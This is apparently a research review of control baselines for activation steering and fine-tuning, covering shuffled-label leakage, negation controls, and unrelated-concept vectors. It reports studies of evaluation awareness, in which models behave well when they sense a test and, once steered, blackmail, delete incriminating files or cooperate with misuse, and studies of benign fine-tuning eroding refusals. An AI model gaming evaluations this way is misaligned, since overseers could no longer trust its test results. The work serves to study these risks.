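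A full pass requires success on both the mean and the tail against every family, so the overall result was negative. Some vectors can apparently meet this standard. In a later study with 999 draws per family and 512 test items, vectors for continuing an English text in French passed every test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Vectors for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. However, none of these passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that slightly relaxed the assumption behind the shuffling.

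Luo and colleagues also tested whether the anti-sycophancy vectors reduce sycophancy. They took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user gets the fact wrong and one in which the user gets it right. A model that isn't sycophantic should correct the first user and agree with the second. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vectors raised the score for correcting mistaken users. But in three of the four, they also lowered the score for agreeing with users who were right, which looks more like a general tendency to contradict users than a tendency to stick to the facts. In the fourth, Qwen's accuracy with mistaken users fell from 79.7% to 78.1% although its score rose.

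The results split differently when human raters read the models' free-form answers. Under steering, DeepSeek stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17.2 percentage points more often, with no clear loss for users who were right. Qwen did so only 1.6 points more often.

The drop in agreement with correct users is a serious side effect for anyone who wants an honest model. Luo and colleagues found it by varying whether the user was right, and did not need a random or shuffled vector to do so.

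### Why shuffled vectors resemble the real one

Some shuffled vectors had nearly the same effect as the real vector because they pointed in nearly the same direction. In the SteerCheck audit, 25.3% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and 4.7% had a cosine above 0.9. The four that had a larger effect than the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Across the shuffled vectors, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage.

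Shuffling shrinks whatever the pairs have in common, and rescaling undoes the shrinking. As an extreme case, suppose all 128 pairs had exactly the same difference $d$, and the coin came up heads 70 times and tails 58 times. The average would be $\tfrac{12}{128}d$, which is short but points in exactly the same direction as the real vector. Rescaling it to full strength would make the "control" identical to the real vector. With 58 heads and 70 tails, the control would be the exact opposite of the real vector.

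In real data the pairs agree only partly, and Luo and colleagues derive a number $A$ that predicts how much leaks. Let $u$ be the direction of the real vector with length 1, and let $p_i = d_i \cdot u$ be the part of each pair's difference along it. The part of the shuffled vector along $u$ is

$$v_{\text{shuf}}\cdot u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\, p_i$$

Its average over coin flips is zero. Because the flips are independent, its variance is $\tfrac{1}{n^2}\sum p_i^2$, so its standard deviation is $\text{rms}(p_i)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square. The same reasoning gives the typical length of the whole shuffled vector as $\text{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine is the first quantity divided by the length, so

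$$\text{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\text{rms}(p_i)}{\text{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

$A^2$ is the share of the pairs' total squared length that lies along the real vector. The number of pairs cancels, so collecting more examples does not make the control cleaner. In the audited case, $A$ was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577, about 40 times that of isotropic vectors. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. $A$ predicted it well (correlation 0.979), although all 21 combinations come from three sets of examples and two related series of Qwen models.

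Leakage is probably worst for the vectors that steer best. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured the average cosine between the individual pair differences and the steering vector, which is closely related to $A$. Across 38 datasets, the correlation between this average and how well the vector steered was between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model. If that carries over to $A$, a dataset that yields an effective vector will also tend to yield shuffled vectors that resemble it.

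The shuffled test is still valid. If the labels were meaningless, either answer in each pair would be equally likely to be labeled positive. The real vector would then be one more outcome of the coin flips, and its rank among the shuffled vectors would be random. A meaningless vector would therefore pass at the 1% level at most 1% of the time, however similar the vectors are to one another.

What leakage changes is the meaning of a failure, because the real vector has to beat near-copies of itself. Pooling all 960 control vectors by their cosine with the real one shows how little separates them near the top:

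| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect as a share of the real one |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector with a cosine of only 0.3 achieved nearly three quarters of the effect. The failure to beat shuffled labels may therefore mean that many similar directions reduce sycophancy about equally well, rather than that the labels were irrelevant. Leakage could also account for some of the 61–76% in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. Luo and colleagues keep their negative verdict but recommend that anyone using shuffled vectors publish $A$ and the cosines, which require no extra model runs.

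The assumption that the labels are interchangeable is a bigger concern than the leakage. If the positive answer in every pair begins with "No", the two answers differ consistently whether or not the concept matters. Luo and colleagues used a separate set of claims to test whether the effect carries over to new data. In 19 of 30 checks on that set, the activations also varied systematically with the truth of the claim or the prompt template.

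One remedy is to balance the coin flips. For the French and toxicity vectors, Luo and colleagues gave a plus sign to exactly eight pairs in every block of 16 and a minus sign to the other eight. Whatever all the pairs share then cancels completely, and in the extreme case above nothing would remain to rescale. However, the real labeling, which gives every pair a plus sign, is no longer a possible draw, so the argument from chance ranks does not apply as it stands.

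### Why Raj's controls stayed near zero

Raj tested many more vectors, with fewer draws for each. The study steered seven behaviors up and down in each of four models. For each case, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest behavioral gain that kept losses on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This produced 109 distinct operating points, each with 20 draws from each control family. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while the same-length, shuffled and KL-matched vectors each averaged between 0.001 and 0.004.

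The averages make the three controls look interchangeable. They look much less so when one counts how often the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 control vectors:

| Model | Operating points | Real vector's mean gain | Beat same-length random | Beat KL-matched random | Beat shuffled-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 0.168 | 95.7% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.088 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
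| Mistral 7B | 30 | 0.163 | 100% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 0.081 | 100% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| All | 109 | 0.124 | 96.3% | 84.4% | 72.5% |

(The 72.5% given earlier for random vectors is the figure for shuffled vectors.) Matching on KL made random vectors harder to beat in every model, as expected if they are weak for their length. Shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat overall, as in SteerCheck. In Llama 3.1, the real vector beat its shuffled versions at barely half of the operating points.

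The two studies also use different standards. In SteerCheck, only 4 of 320 shuffled vectors beat the real one, which puts it above the 98th percentile and counts as a success by Raj's criterion. With 20 draws, the chance that none would beat such a vector is $(1 - 4/320)^{20}$, or about 78%, close to Raj's 72.5%. Much of the apparent conflict thus comes from reporting an average in one study and a strict pass or fail in the other. Raj treats the percentile comparison as descriptive because 20 draws are too few for a proper significance test.

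Raj's random vectors averaged about zero, while SteerCheck's reached 26.5% of the real effect, most likely because Raj steers in both directions and counts movement in the intended direction as a gain. If disturbing a model lowers its sycophancy whichever way the vector points, the drop counts as a gain when the aim is less sycophancy and as a loss when the aim is more, so the two largely cancel. SteerCheck steers only against sycophancy, so the whole drop would count as a gain.

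Answer letters can hide effects in a similar way. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strong push can simply make the model favor one answer token. If each letter is the right answer equally often, this push raises the score on half the questions and lowers it on the rest, so a large effect looks like none. Raj scores answers by meaning, not by letter, so a shuffled vector that pushed the model hard toward "A" could still have an average effect close to zero.

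Shuffled vectors may well do this in CAA datasets, where the two halves of a pair differ only in the final letter. If the positive answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, the letter's contribution largely cancels in the real vector. But it remains in every individual pair, and random signs remove it no better than they remove the concept. It also makes the pairs agree less with the real vector, which lowers $A$. In SteerCheck's examples, the word "No" is always on the positive side, which raises $A$. Raj's shuffled vectors may therefore leak less than SteerCheck's, and calculating $A$ from the same activations would show whether they do.

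The studies differ in other ways that could affect their results. SteerCheck measures a logit gap, which has no upper limit, whereas Raj measures a probability, which has little room to rise when the intended answer is already likely. Raj also selected each layer for its large effect on validation questions and matched the shuffled vectors to the real ones only in length, so the shuffled vectors may have changed the output less.

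### Subtracting the vector

The simplest control is the real vector with its sign reversed. Negation keeps the length the same and, because $\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 v^\top F v$ does not depend on the sign, keeps the off-target KL roughly the same without any search. In the SteerCheck audit, adding the vector moved the score by +4.23, and subtracting it moved the score by −3.90.

These two numbers separate the part of an effect that depends on the vector's sign from the part that does not:

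$$\text{signed part} = \frac{\Delta(v) - \Delta(-v)}{2}, \qquad \text{unsigned part} = \frac{\Delta(v) + \Delta(-v)}{2}$$

Here the signed part is 4.07 and the unsigned part is 0.17. General damage would appear in the unsigned part, because it lowers the score whether the vector is added or subtracted, so there is very little of it. On new questions in Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, both adding and subtracting the vector lowered the score.

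Negation also indicates that the average effect of random vectors, 1.12, is not a fixed amount that every vector contributes. If it were, the real vector's direction would account for the remaining 3.11 of its effect, and subtracting the vector would give $1.12 - 3.11 = -1.99$. Luo and colleagues measured a drop about twice as large.

The same split works for side effects, and researchers who steer in both directions already have the data. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gives to correct MMLU answers, which was 0.63 without steering. Adding the hallucination vector raised this to 0.64 and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.57, so the signed part is 0.035 and the unsigned part is −0.025. For the vector that encourages coordination with other AIs, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61, so the signed part is 0.005 and the unsigned part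 is −0.015. Mild general damage would produce this second pattern, but differences this small on 570 questions could also be due to chance.

A large signed part shows that the vector's direction matters, but not which concept the vector represents. For example, subtracting a vector that makes the model favor the letter C will make the model favor C less.

### What matching leaves to compare in side effects

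Off-target KL, the total change in a model's output on unrelated prompts, is itself a measure of side effects. Matching the real vector and the controls on it therefore fixes part of the result when a study measures side effects rather than the target effect, because the comparison can no longer show that the real vector disturbs unrelated output more than a random one does.

Matching on KL divergence directly affects some common measures. On text sampled from the unedited model, the expected rise in log perplexity is exactly the KL divergence, so with $\kappa = 0.1$, perplexity would rise by about 10.5% for every vector, real or random. Human-written text does not follow the model's probabilities exactly, but the rise should still be broadly similar. Raj's 6.63% increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text fairly describes the side effect of steering, but a KL-matched control could provide little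 evidence about whether the real vector's direction caused it.

Vectors with the same $\kappa$ can still differ in which behaviors they change. Suppose a real vector and a set of random vectors all have $\kappa = 0.1$. The real vector shifts political answers by 8 points and lowers arithmetic accuracy by 2 points, while the random vectors typically shift political answers by 1 point and lower arithmetic accuracy by 3. The political shift then depends on the real vector's direction. The real vector also caused the arithmetic loss, but that loss is no larger than one would expect from any disturbance of that size.

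The choice of matching prompts matters more for measuring side effects than for measuring the target effect. Raj calibrates on prompts from the six other behaviors, which is reasonable for testing whether a vector steers its own behavior but would be a poor basis for measuring spillover onto those six. The procedure would strengthen each random vector until it changed the answers to such prompts as much as the real vector does, so the comparison would miss part of the spillover. Prompts that are too remote cause the opposite problem, because two vectors can have the same off-target KL on encyclopedia articles and disturb the answers to political questions very unequally. A researcher can avoid both problems by matching on a separate neutral set and reporting the divergence on the side-effect prompts as its own result.

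To test whether a vector causes more disturbance than necessary, its off-target changes must be compared with those of another vector at the same target effect. Wang and colleagues do this for three verb forms, such as "run" and "runs". They steer until the intended form reaches a set probability, then measure the divergence over all other tokens on the same prompts. CAA typically disturbed those tokens 1.4 times as much as their own method in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much in Qwen3-8B. Random vectors are seldom usable in this comparison because they seldom produce the target effect.

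Leakage in shuffled vectors also distorts the side-effect comparison. Suppose the real vector shifts political answers by 8 points, and other vectors shift them in proportion to their cosine with it. A shuffled vector with a cosine of 0.5 then shifts them by 4 points, and one with a cosine of −0.5 shifts them by 4 points the other way. The average shift is zero, but with SteerCheck's spread of cosines, leakage alone produces a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The real shift would be only 1.7 standard deviations from the average and would look unremarkable, even though, in this example, it comes entirely from the real vector's direction.

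Plotting each shuffled vector's side effect against its cosine with the real direction avoids this mistake. If the real direction causes the political shift, the shift will grow with the cosine and change sign when the cosine does. If the question format causes it, shuffled vectors with cosines near zero will also move political answers, some to the left and some to the right.

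## Vectors built for unrelated concepts

Shuffled-label vectors often resemble the real vector because both come from the same examples. Researchers can avoid this by using the same method to build a vector from examples of a concept unrelated to the trait. For instance, if a vector against flattery makes a model sound more conservative, they can test whether a vector for using analogies does the same.

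To build the control, a researcher picks a concept with no intended link to the trait or the off-target behaviors, and writes as many contrasting pairs for it as the trait vector had. The pairs use the same template, and the activations come from the same layer and token. The researcher then scales the new vector to match the trait vector's length or off-target KL, and measures every off-target behavior under each vector. With several unrelated concepts, the researcher can check whether the trait vector's effect on a behavior stands out from the spread of the other vectors' effects.

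Unlike a shuffled vector, whose random signs cancel much of what the pairs have in common, a vector built for an unrelated concept keeps what its pairs share. It therefore pushes the model toward something the model represents, as the trait vector does and a random direction seldom does. However, its examples also differ from the trait vector's in subject matter, and the vector may still be related to the trait even though the researcher meant the examples to be unrelated.

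### Side effects among 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues measured many steered behaviors, and each can serve as a control for the others, although the study was not designed for this purpose. They made each vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behavior they targeted. They tested each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, which ranged from vague requests such as "Book me a flight" to borderline harmful ones. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the judged scores against steering strength. They calculated each side effect as the average slope of these lines multiplied by the range of strengths tested.

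Between 33% and 50% of the behavior pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behavior steered. Random directions produced a shift of about 0.007 points. That check was small, with six cells and one sampling seed, but the researchers ran it at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. The median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about 30 times the shift from random directions, which seems too large to be a general disturbance.

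It looks much less special next to the other concept vectors:

| Model | Pairs with a significant side effect | Median significant shift | Pairs that reach the median | 90th percentile of significant shifts | Pairs that reach the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33% | 0.20 | 16% | 0.44 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 0.25 | 24% | 0.78 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.76 | 5% |

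The shares of pairs that reach each value follow from the other columns if we assume that the non-significant shifts are smaller than the significant ones. In Gemma-3-12B, about one pair in four has a side effect of 0.25 or more. A side effect must reach about 0.78 to be in the top 5%.

Pooling all the behaviors still overstates some side effects, because some behaviors move more easily than others. Which behavior is measured explains 34–49% of the variance in the size of a side effect, while which behavior is steered explains only 5–15%. Ong and colleagues also built a method for forecasting side effects before steering, but it identified the largest ones less accurately than a simple ranking of behaviors by their average response to other vectors.

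In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for explaining refusals more clearly raised initiative, the habit of volunteering suggestions that the user didn't ask for, by 1.09 points. At least two other vectors had effects nearly as large. One for adding security checks to code raised initiative by 0.92, and one for minimal answers lowered it by 0.90. These effects are a fairer comparison for the 1.09 than 0.007 is. The 1.09 is far larger than 0.007, and it would be easy to invent a reason why a model that explains its rules also becomes more forthcoming.

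### The shared pattern of elaboration

Many of these side effects have a common source. Write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the effect of steering behavior $i$ on behavior $j$, and split it into two parts:

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i\, b_j + r_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is how strongly vector $i$ makes answers more elaborate, $b_j$ is how strongly behavior $j$ responds to elaboration, and $r_{ij}$ is what remains for that pair. The product $a_i b_j$ accounts for about 64% of the variance in all three models. $b_j$ is positive for initiative, giving examples and building an explanation in steps, and negative for punchy copy and minimal answers. The values of $a_i$ correlate at 0.93 to 0.94 with how much each vector lengthens the model's answers.

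Ong and colleagues tested whether the leading pattern arose because the judge model gives longer answers higher scores. They estimated how scores depend on length in unsteered answers and removed that dependence from the scores of steered answers. The leading pattern still explained 71–76% of the variance. Overlap between the rating scales cannot account for it either, because in unsteered answers the leading pattern explains at most 10% of the variance in the judged scores.

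Suppose a vector for honesty also lengthens answers and raises initiative by 0.6 points. Random directions barely change answer length, so the spillover measured against them is about 0.6. If unrelated vectors that lengthen answers by the same amount raise initiative by 0.5, the spillover measured against those vectors is 0.1. Both figures are correct. The larger one is the change in initiative a developer can expect from switching the vector on, and the smaller one is the part of that change that needs an explanation involving honesty.

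Unrelated vectors control for answer length only if they lengthen answers about as much as the trait vector does. A mixed set will include vectors that shorten answers and so lower initiative, which means the set's average effect on initiative may be close to zero. A researcher can avoid this problem by plotting each control's side effect against its change in answer length, then checking whether the trait vector lies off the line fitted to the controls.

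The shared pattern does not fully explain the side effects. The remainder $r_{ij}$ is larger than the shared part in 43–50% of the significant side effects, and 80–85% of all significant side effects keep their sign after the shared part is removed. Side effects in general therefore can't be dismissed as a result of longer answers. The remainders are modest, though. Their median size is between 0.08 and 0.14, close to the smallest effect the study could typically detect (0.10 to 0.12).

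On four core safety behaviors, the shared pattern accounts for 41–43% of the squared side effects in the two Gemma models and 60% in Qwen. A change in refusals is therefore more likely to look distinctive in Gemma than in Qwen when compared with the effects of other concept vectors, even if it is equally large in both when compared with those of random vectors.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

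Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used steering to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass safety evaluations and might then misbehave in use. Anthropic therefore subtracts a vector for evaluation awareness and checks whether misaligned behavior increases. The side effect is the main finding here, and the argument holds only if the increase comes from the loss of awareness rather than from steering itself.

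In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reports tests with 14 vectors. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, many of them with a recognizable meaning. The other four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. The tests used 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in more than 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action. Subtracting any of the vectors made it mention this less often. Subtracting some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most.

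The control was ten SAE features drawn at random and scaled to the same length as the chosen features. They reduced talk of testing less than the chosen features did and produced no misaligned actions. This is decent evidence against the idea that any strong perturbation makes the model misbehave. It is also a tougher comparison than random directions would have been, because each SAE feature is a direction the model uses.

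Vectors built for unrelated concepts are a weaker control for the four prompt-pair vectors, because these came from a different method and differed in length, and Anthropic tuned the strengths ad hoc. Anthropic also writes that it cannot definitively rule out that its vectors combine evaluation awareness with alignment itself. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the model may have entered a mode of taking every available action, or that steering may have degraded its reasoning somewhat.

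For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic switched to control vectors built from unrelated concepts, which the system card calls "random control vectors". Each is the difference between the model's activations on two sentences that have similar structure and no bearing on alignment, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Anthropic steered every layer at once. The added vector was about a tenth as long as a typical activation in the middle of the model, which was roughly the strongest steering that kept garbled output negligible.

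One of the four awareness vectors contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation. Subtracting it moderately increased misaligned behavior in automated audits, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and reduced talk of being tested. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects on both measures.

The train sentences make it unlikely that steering with any pair of sentences would have done the same. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that the vector with the largest effect on awareness had the largest effect on behavior. But a single vector that happened to carry both awareness and caution would give the same result. Anthropic also had four chances to find a vector that stood out. If the four were no different from $K$ controls, one of them would still have the largest effect with probability $4/(4+K)$, which is 29% even with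 ten controls. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how large the gap between that vector and the controls is, compared with how much the controls differ from one another.

In three further tests, including blackmail and research sabotage, misaligned behavior stayed near zero in every condition. This is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but we can learn little about the controls from these tests, because a control can't reveal a spurious effect when behavior barely changes.

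In the later Claude Mythos Preview, steering against awareness again increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card. The notes also describe a positive correlation between awareness and misaligned behavior across six steering conditions. Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite trend. If the notes are right, lost awareness cannot fully explain steering's effects on these models.

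Researchers can run a different kind of check when they know how the model would behave outside a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, which is also the source of some of Anthropic's contrasting prompts. They trained a model on documents describing it as a model that uses Python type hints (notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. Because they had chosen this difference themselves, they could tell that steering made the model act as if it were deployed. Comparison with an unrelated vector can show only that an effect is unusual, not that it is the intended one.

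### The bookshelf vector in GLM-5

The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, reports that some unrelated vectors changed the blackmail rate as much as the vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness did.

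One of these control vectors contrasted placing a book on the bottom shelf with placing it on the top shelf. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. Steering toward the top shelf led to no blackmail, and the model often said it was in an evaluation. The effects of general damage would not reverse with the vector's sign, so the direction mattered, even though it had no apparent connection to blackmail or testing.

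Unrelated vectors are useful as controls because they can change a model's behavior. Smith concludes that they are not neutral and that laboratories should rely on them less, but the second conclusion does not follow from the first. If a vector about bookshelves changes the rate of blackmail as much as a vector about testing does, then the testing vector's effect is not evidence that its meaning mattered. A researcher who had used only random directions might never have found this out.

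The result is weaker evidence against the broader idea that evaluation awareness restrains GLM-5. The bookshelf vector changed both awareness and blackmail as this idea predicts, with more talk of testing and no blackmail. Perhaps many directions affect awareness, which in turn affects blackmail. Or the vectors may change something else that affects both, such as how closely the model reads the scenario. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone is confident of it.

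In other results from GLM-5, effects did not always grow with steering strength, and sometimes reversed. A single vector could make the model mention testing less often and also make it less likely to misbehave in the answers that did not mention testing. If the vector only reduced the model's awareness of being tested, one would not expect those answers to become safer.

The controls had little effect in Opus 4.6 and a large one in GLM-5, but the tests differed as well as the models. Anthropic's main comparison averages over audits of many situations, where a vector's accidental effects may partly cancel. The blackmail result comes from a single scenario, where GLM-5 seems close enough to a tipping point that a modest push in either direction can decide the outcome. Opus 4.6 hardly ever blackmailed anyone under any vector, so the same scenario could not have exposed the problem there. An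 unrelated vector that looks harmless in one model or test may therefore not be harmless in another.

### Matching on capability loss

Steering can also make a model misbehave by making it less capable. A model that reasons poorly may fail to notice that a request is harmful. Commenters on Anthropic's experiments have proposed controlling for this by strengthening each unrelated vector until it reduces the model's capability as much as the awareness vector does, and then comparing misaligned behavior. If the awareness vector still causes more misaligned behavior, lost capability does not explain the difference.

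The proposal addresses a weakness of matching vectors by length. Ong and colleagues come close to it, because they limited each vector's strength to the highest level it could reach before the text degenerated. Perplexity could rise by at most 20%, and the text could not become too repetitive. In Gemma-3-4B, the limits for different behaviors ranged from 0.008 to 0.06, a factor of 7.5. A comparison at equal length would have pushed some vectors well past their limits or left others far below them.

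This choice can reverse the ranking of vectors. The table compares three groups in Gemma-3-12B by their maximum strength. The last column is the average side effect per unit of strength times the full range of strengths tested, from the negative limit to the positive one.

| Maximum strength | Median side effect per unit of strength | Median side effect over the full range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.03 | 0.20 |
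| 0.04 | 3.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.06 | 2.24 | 0.27 |

At equal strength, the vectors in the top row have more than twice the side effects of those in the bottom row. But when each vector's strength is raised to its own limit, the top-row vectors have somewhat smaller side effects than the bottom-row ones.

The main objection to matching on capability is that capability losses are hard to measure. Suppose steering changes whether the model answers correctly on 10% of a benchmark's questions, with slightly more answers becoming wrong than becoming right. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for a measured loss of 2 points then runs from about 0 to 4 points. Narrowing it to half a point either side would take about 15,000 questions for every vector at every strength.

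Choosing the benchmark is harder still. The GLM-5 team monitored MATH, a set of competition problems, and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. A vector could leave both scores intact and still impair the model's ability to connect two emails in a long scenario, and the model may need that connection to recognize that an action is wrong. Anthropic found no significant effect on two biology tasks in Opus 4.6, so matching on those tasks would hardly constrain the controls. A benchmark can also be too close to what the experiment studies. If it measures the ability to notice a test, matching will remove the effect that the experiment is meant to detect.

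There is also disagreement about what a matched control would prove. Sceptics argue that the most worrying misbehavior may depend on high capability, so a steered model that has lost some capability cannot show how the original would act. Defenders reply that if misbehavior changes gradually with capability, the steered model still gives a useful bound on the original's behavior, as long as the loss is smaller than the gap between two generations of models. The sceptics answer that a model might behave well until it is capable enough to get away with misbehaving, and then change abruptly. Matching helps determine whether two damaged models differ for reasons other than the damage, but it can't settle how either compares with an undamaged model.

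### Choosing concepts without choosing the answer

The choice of unrelated concept can decide the result. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative significantly changed 36 of the 66 other behaviors, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed only 9. Without misreporting anything, a researcher could make a trait vector's side effects look distinctive by using the harmful-intent vector as the control, or ordinary by using the initiative vector.

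Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to picking a neutral concept. Ong and colleagues compared the written definitions of their behaviors and found that this similarity explained only a few percent of the variation in side effects. The cosine between two steering vectors explained somewhat more, but at most 23%, even with the best of several adjustments. Vectors that pointed more toward refusal did not raise refusal more. A low cosine with the trait vector therefore does not guarantee that a concept will have unrelated effects.

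How two concepts are related also depends on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. So even if a trait vector doesn't affect some concept, that concept's vector may still affect the trait or something else.

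It is better to draw the concepts at random from a list fixed before anyone has seen results. Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviors could serve as such a list, and so could the features of a sparse autoencoder, from which Anthropic drew its ten controls for Sonnet 4.5. The researcher can exclude concepts with an obvious link to the trait if the exclusion rule is written down in advance. Every vector drawn then stays in the comparison unless it fails a test unrelated to the off-target results, such as whether it changes its own concept or leaves the text coherent. Dropping the bookshelf vector because it changes blackmail behavior would guarantee a favorable comparison.

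The list also determines what the comparison can show. Anthropic's train sentences have a similar structure to its awareness sentences but do not mention an assistant, a user or an AI, so comparing the two cannot rule out that the vector for testing worked because it came from sentences about the assistant. A closer control might contrast an AI having a conversation in the morning with one having a conversation in the evening. If that vector had the same effect, the effect would come from descriptions of the assistant rather than from testing.

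Comparing closely related vectors can further narrow down the cause of a side effect. A vector that contrasts automated grading with human review might increase misalignment by steering toward the automated grader or away from the human. The post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* examines this by comparing it with a second vector that has its own human-grader direction. Steering toward the human grader reduced misalignment with both vectors. The post also discusses two very similar vectors, with the hypothesis that they mainly share the presence of a grader. The difference between them would then represent little more than human versus automated grading, a possibility that a comparison with a sentence about trains would not have raised.

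## Fine-tuning on neutral data

Neutral fine-tuning is the closest equivalent to replacing a steering vector with a random one. The researcher trains the same starting model with the same recipe, but on examples that are not supposed to teach any value, and scores it on the same off-target behaviors. If a behavior changes as much in this model as in the value-tuned one, the change is poor evidence that the value caused a side effect.

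Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, report a result that calls for such a control. They trained eight open models toward 15 values, including honesty, empathy, deception and violence. All 15 made the models' language more human-like, and the models became more validating and sycophantic. Perhaps every value has this effect, but a side effect shared by honesty and deception could also come from the training method, which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers to the other.

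A researcher could train a control model on pairs drawn at random from the same collections, but which answer the training favors also matters. When a value appeared only in the answer that the original raters had rejected, Arora and colleagues swapped the two answers so that training always favored the value. As a result, 48% to 64% of the pairs, depending on the value, pushed the model toward the answer that raters considered worse. A control without swapped pairs would miss any effect of this.

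### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed early on how large the effect of ordinary training can be. They trained two chat models for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on Alpaca and Dolly, general collections of instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

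| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ within a model because each dataset has its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after training.)

Suppose a developer trains GPT-3.5 Turbo to value adventure, and its harmfulness rate rises from 5% to 30%. If training it on Alpaca instead also produces a rate of 30%, the spillover is 25 percentage points relative to the unedited model but zero relative to the Alpaca-trained model.

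Later studies disagree about how large this loss has to be. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% with a well-chosen learning rate, batch size and number of steps. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful requests a model fulfilled from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%.

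*Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) showed that unusual examples from a harmless dataset are especially damaging. But Guo and colleagues found that three sets of examples did similar damage: random ones, those whose training updates conflicted most with safety, and those whose updates conflicted least. Removing the high-conflict examples would therefore not make a dataset neutral.

Guo and colleagues attribute the damage to a signal for complying that becomes stronger in the model's last layers after training. The middle layers still carry a competing signal for refusing harmful requests. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase, without any retraining, cut the rate of harmful answers by 50%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. If this explanation is right, refusals are among the behaviors most likely to change under any training, so a neutral control is especially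 important for claims that a value edit weakened them.

### No dataset is neutral by default

Whether training data is neutral depends on who wrote the answers as well as what they contain. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that trained GPT-4o on human-written answers. The benign datasets included correct math solutions, secure code and ordinary questions and answers. After 5–10 training steps, models began to give mildly incoherent and misaligned answers. One model, trained on harmless Python functions, gave incoherent answers 8% of the time and misaligned ones 2% of the time. When asked how to keep a neighbor off the lawn, it suggested a "no trespassing" sign and, if that failed, urinating on the lawn every morning.

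This is probably not emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow training on narrowly bad examples. Datasets with flawed or malicious answers produced only slightly more misalignment than their benign counterparts, and not consistently. The internal "toxic persona" feature that the OpenAI researchers linked to emergent misalignment stayed mostly inactive. Misalignment fell below 1% for every dataset when models that were too incoherent were excluded.

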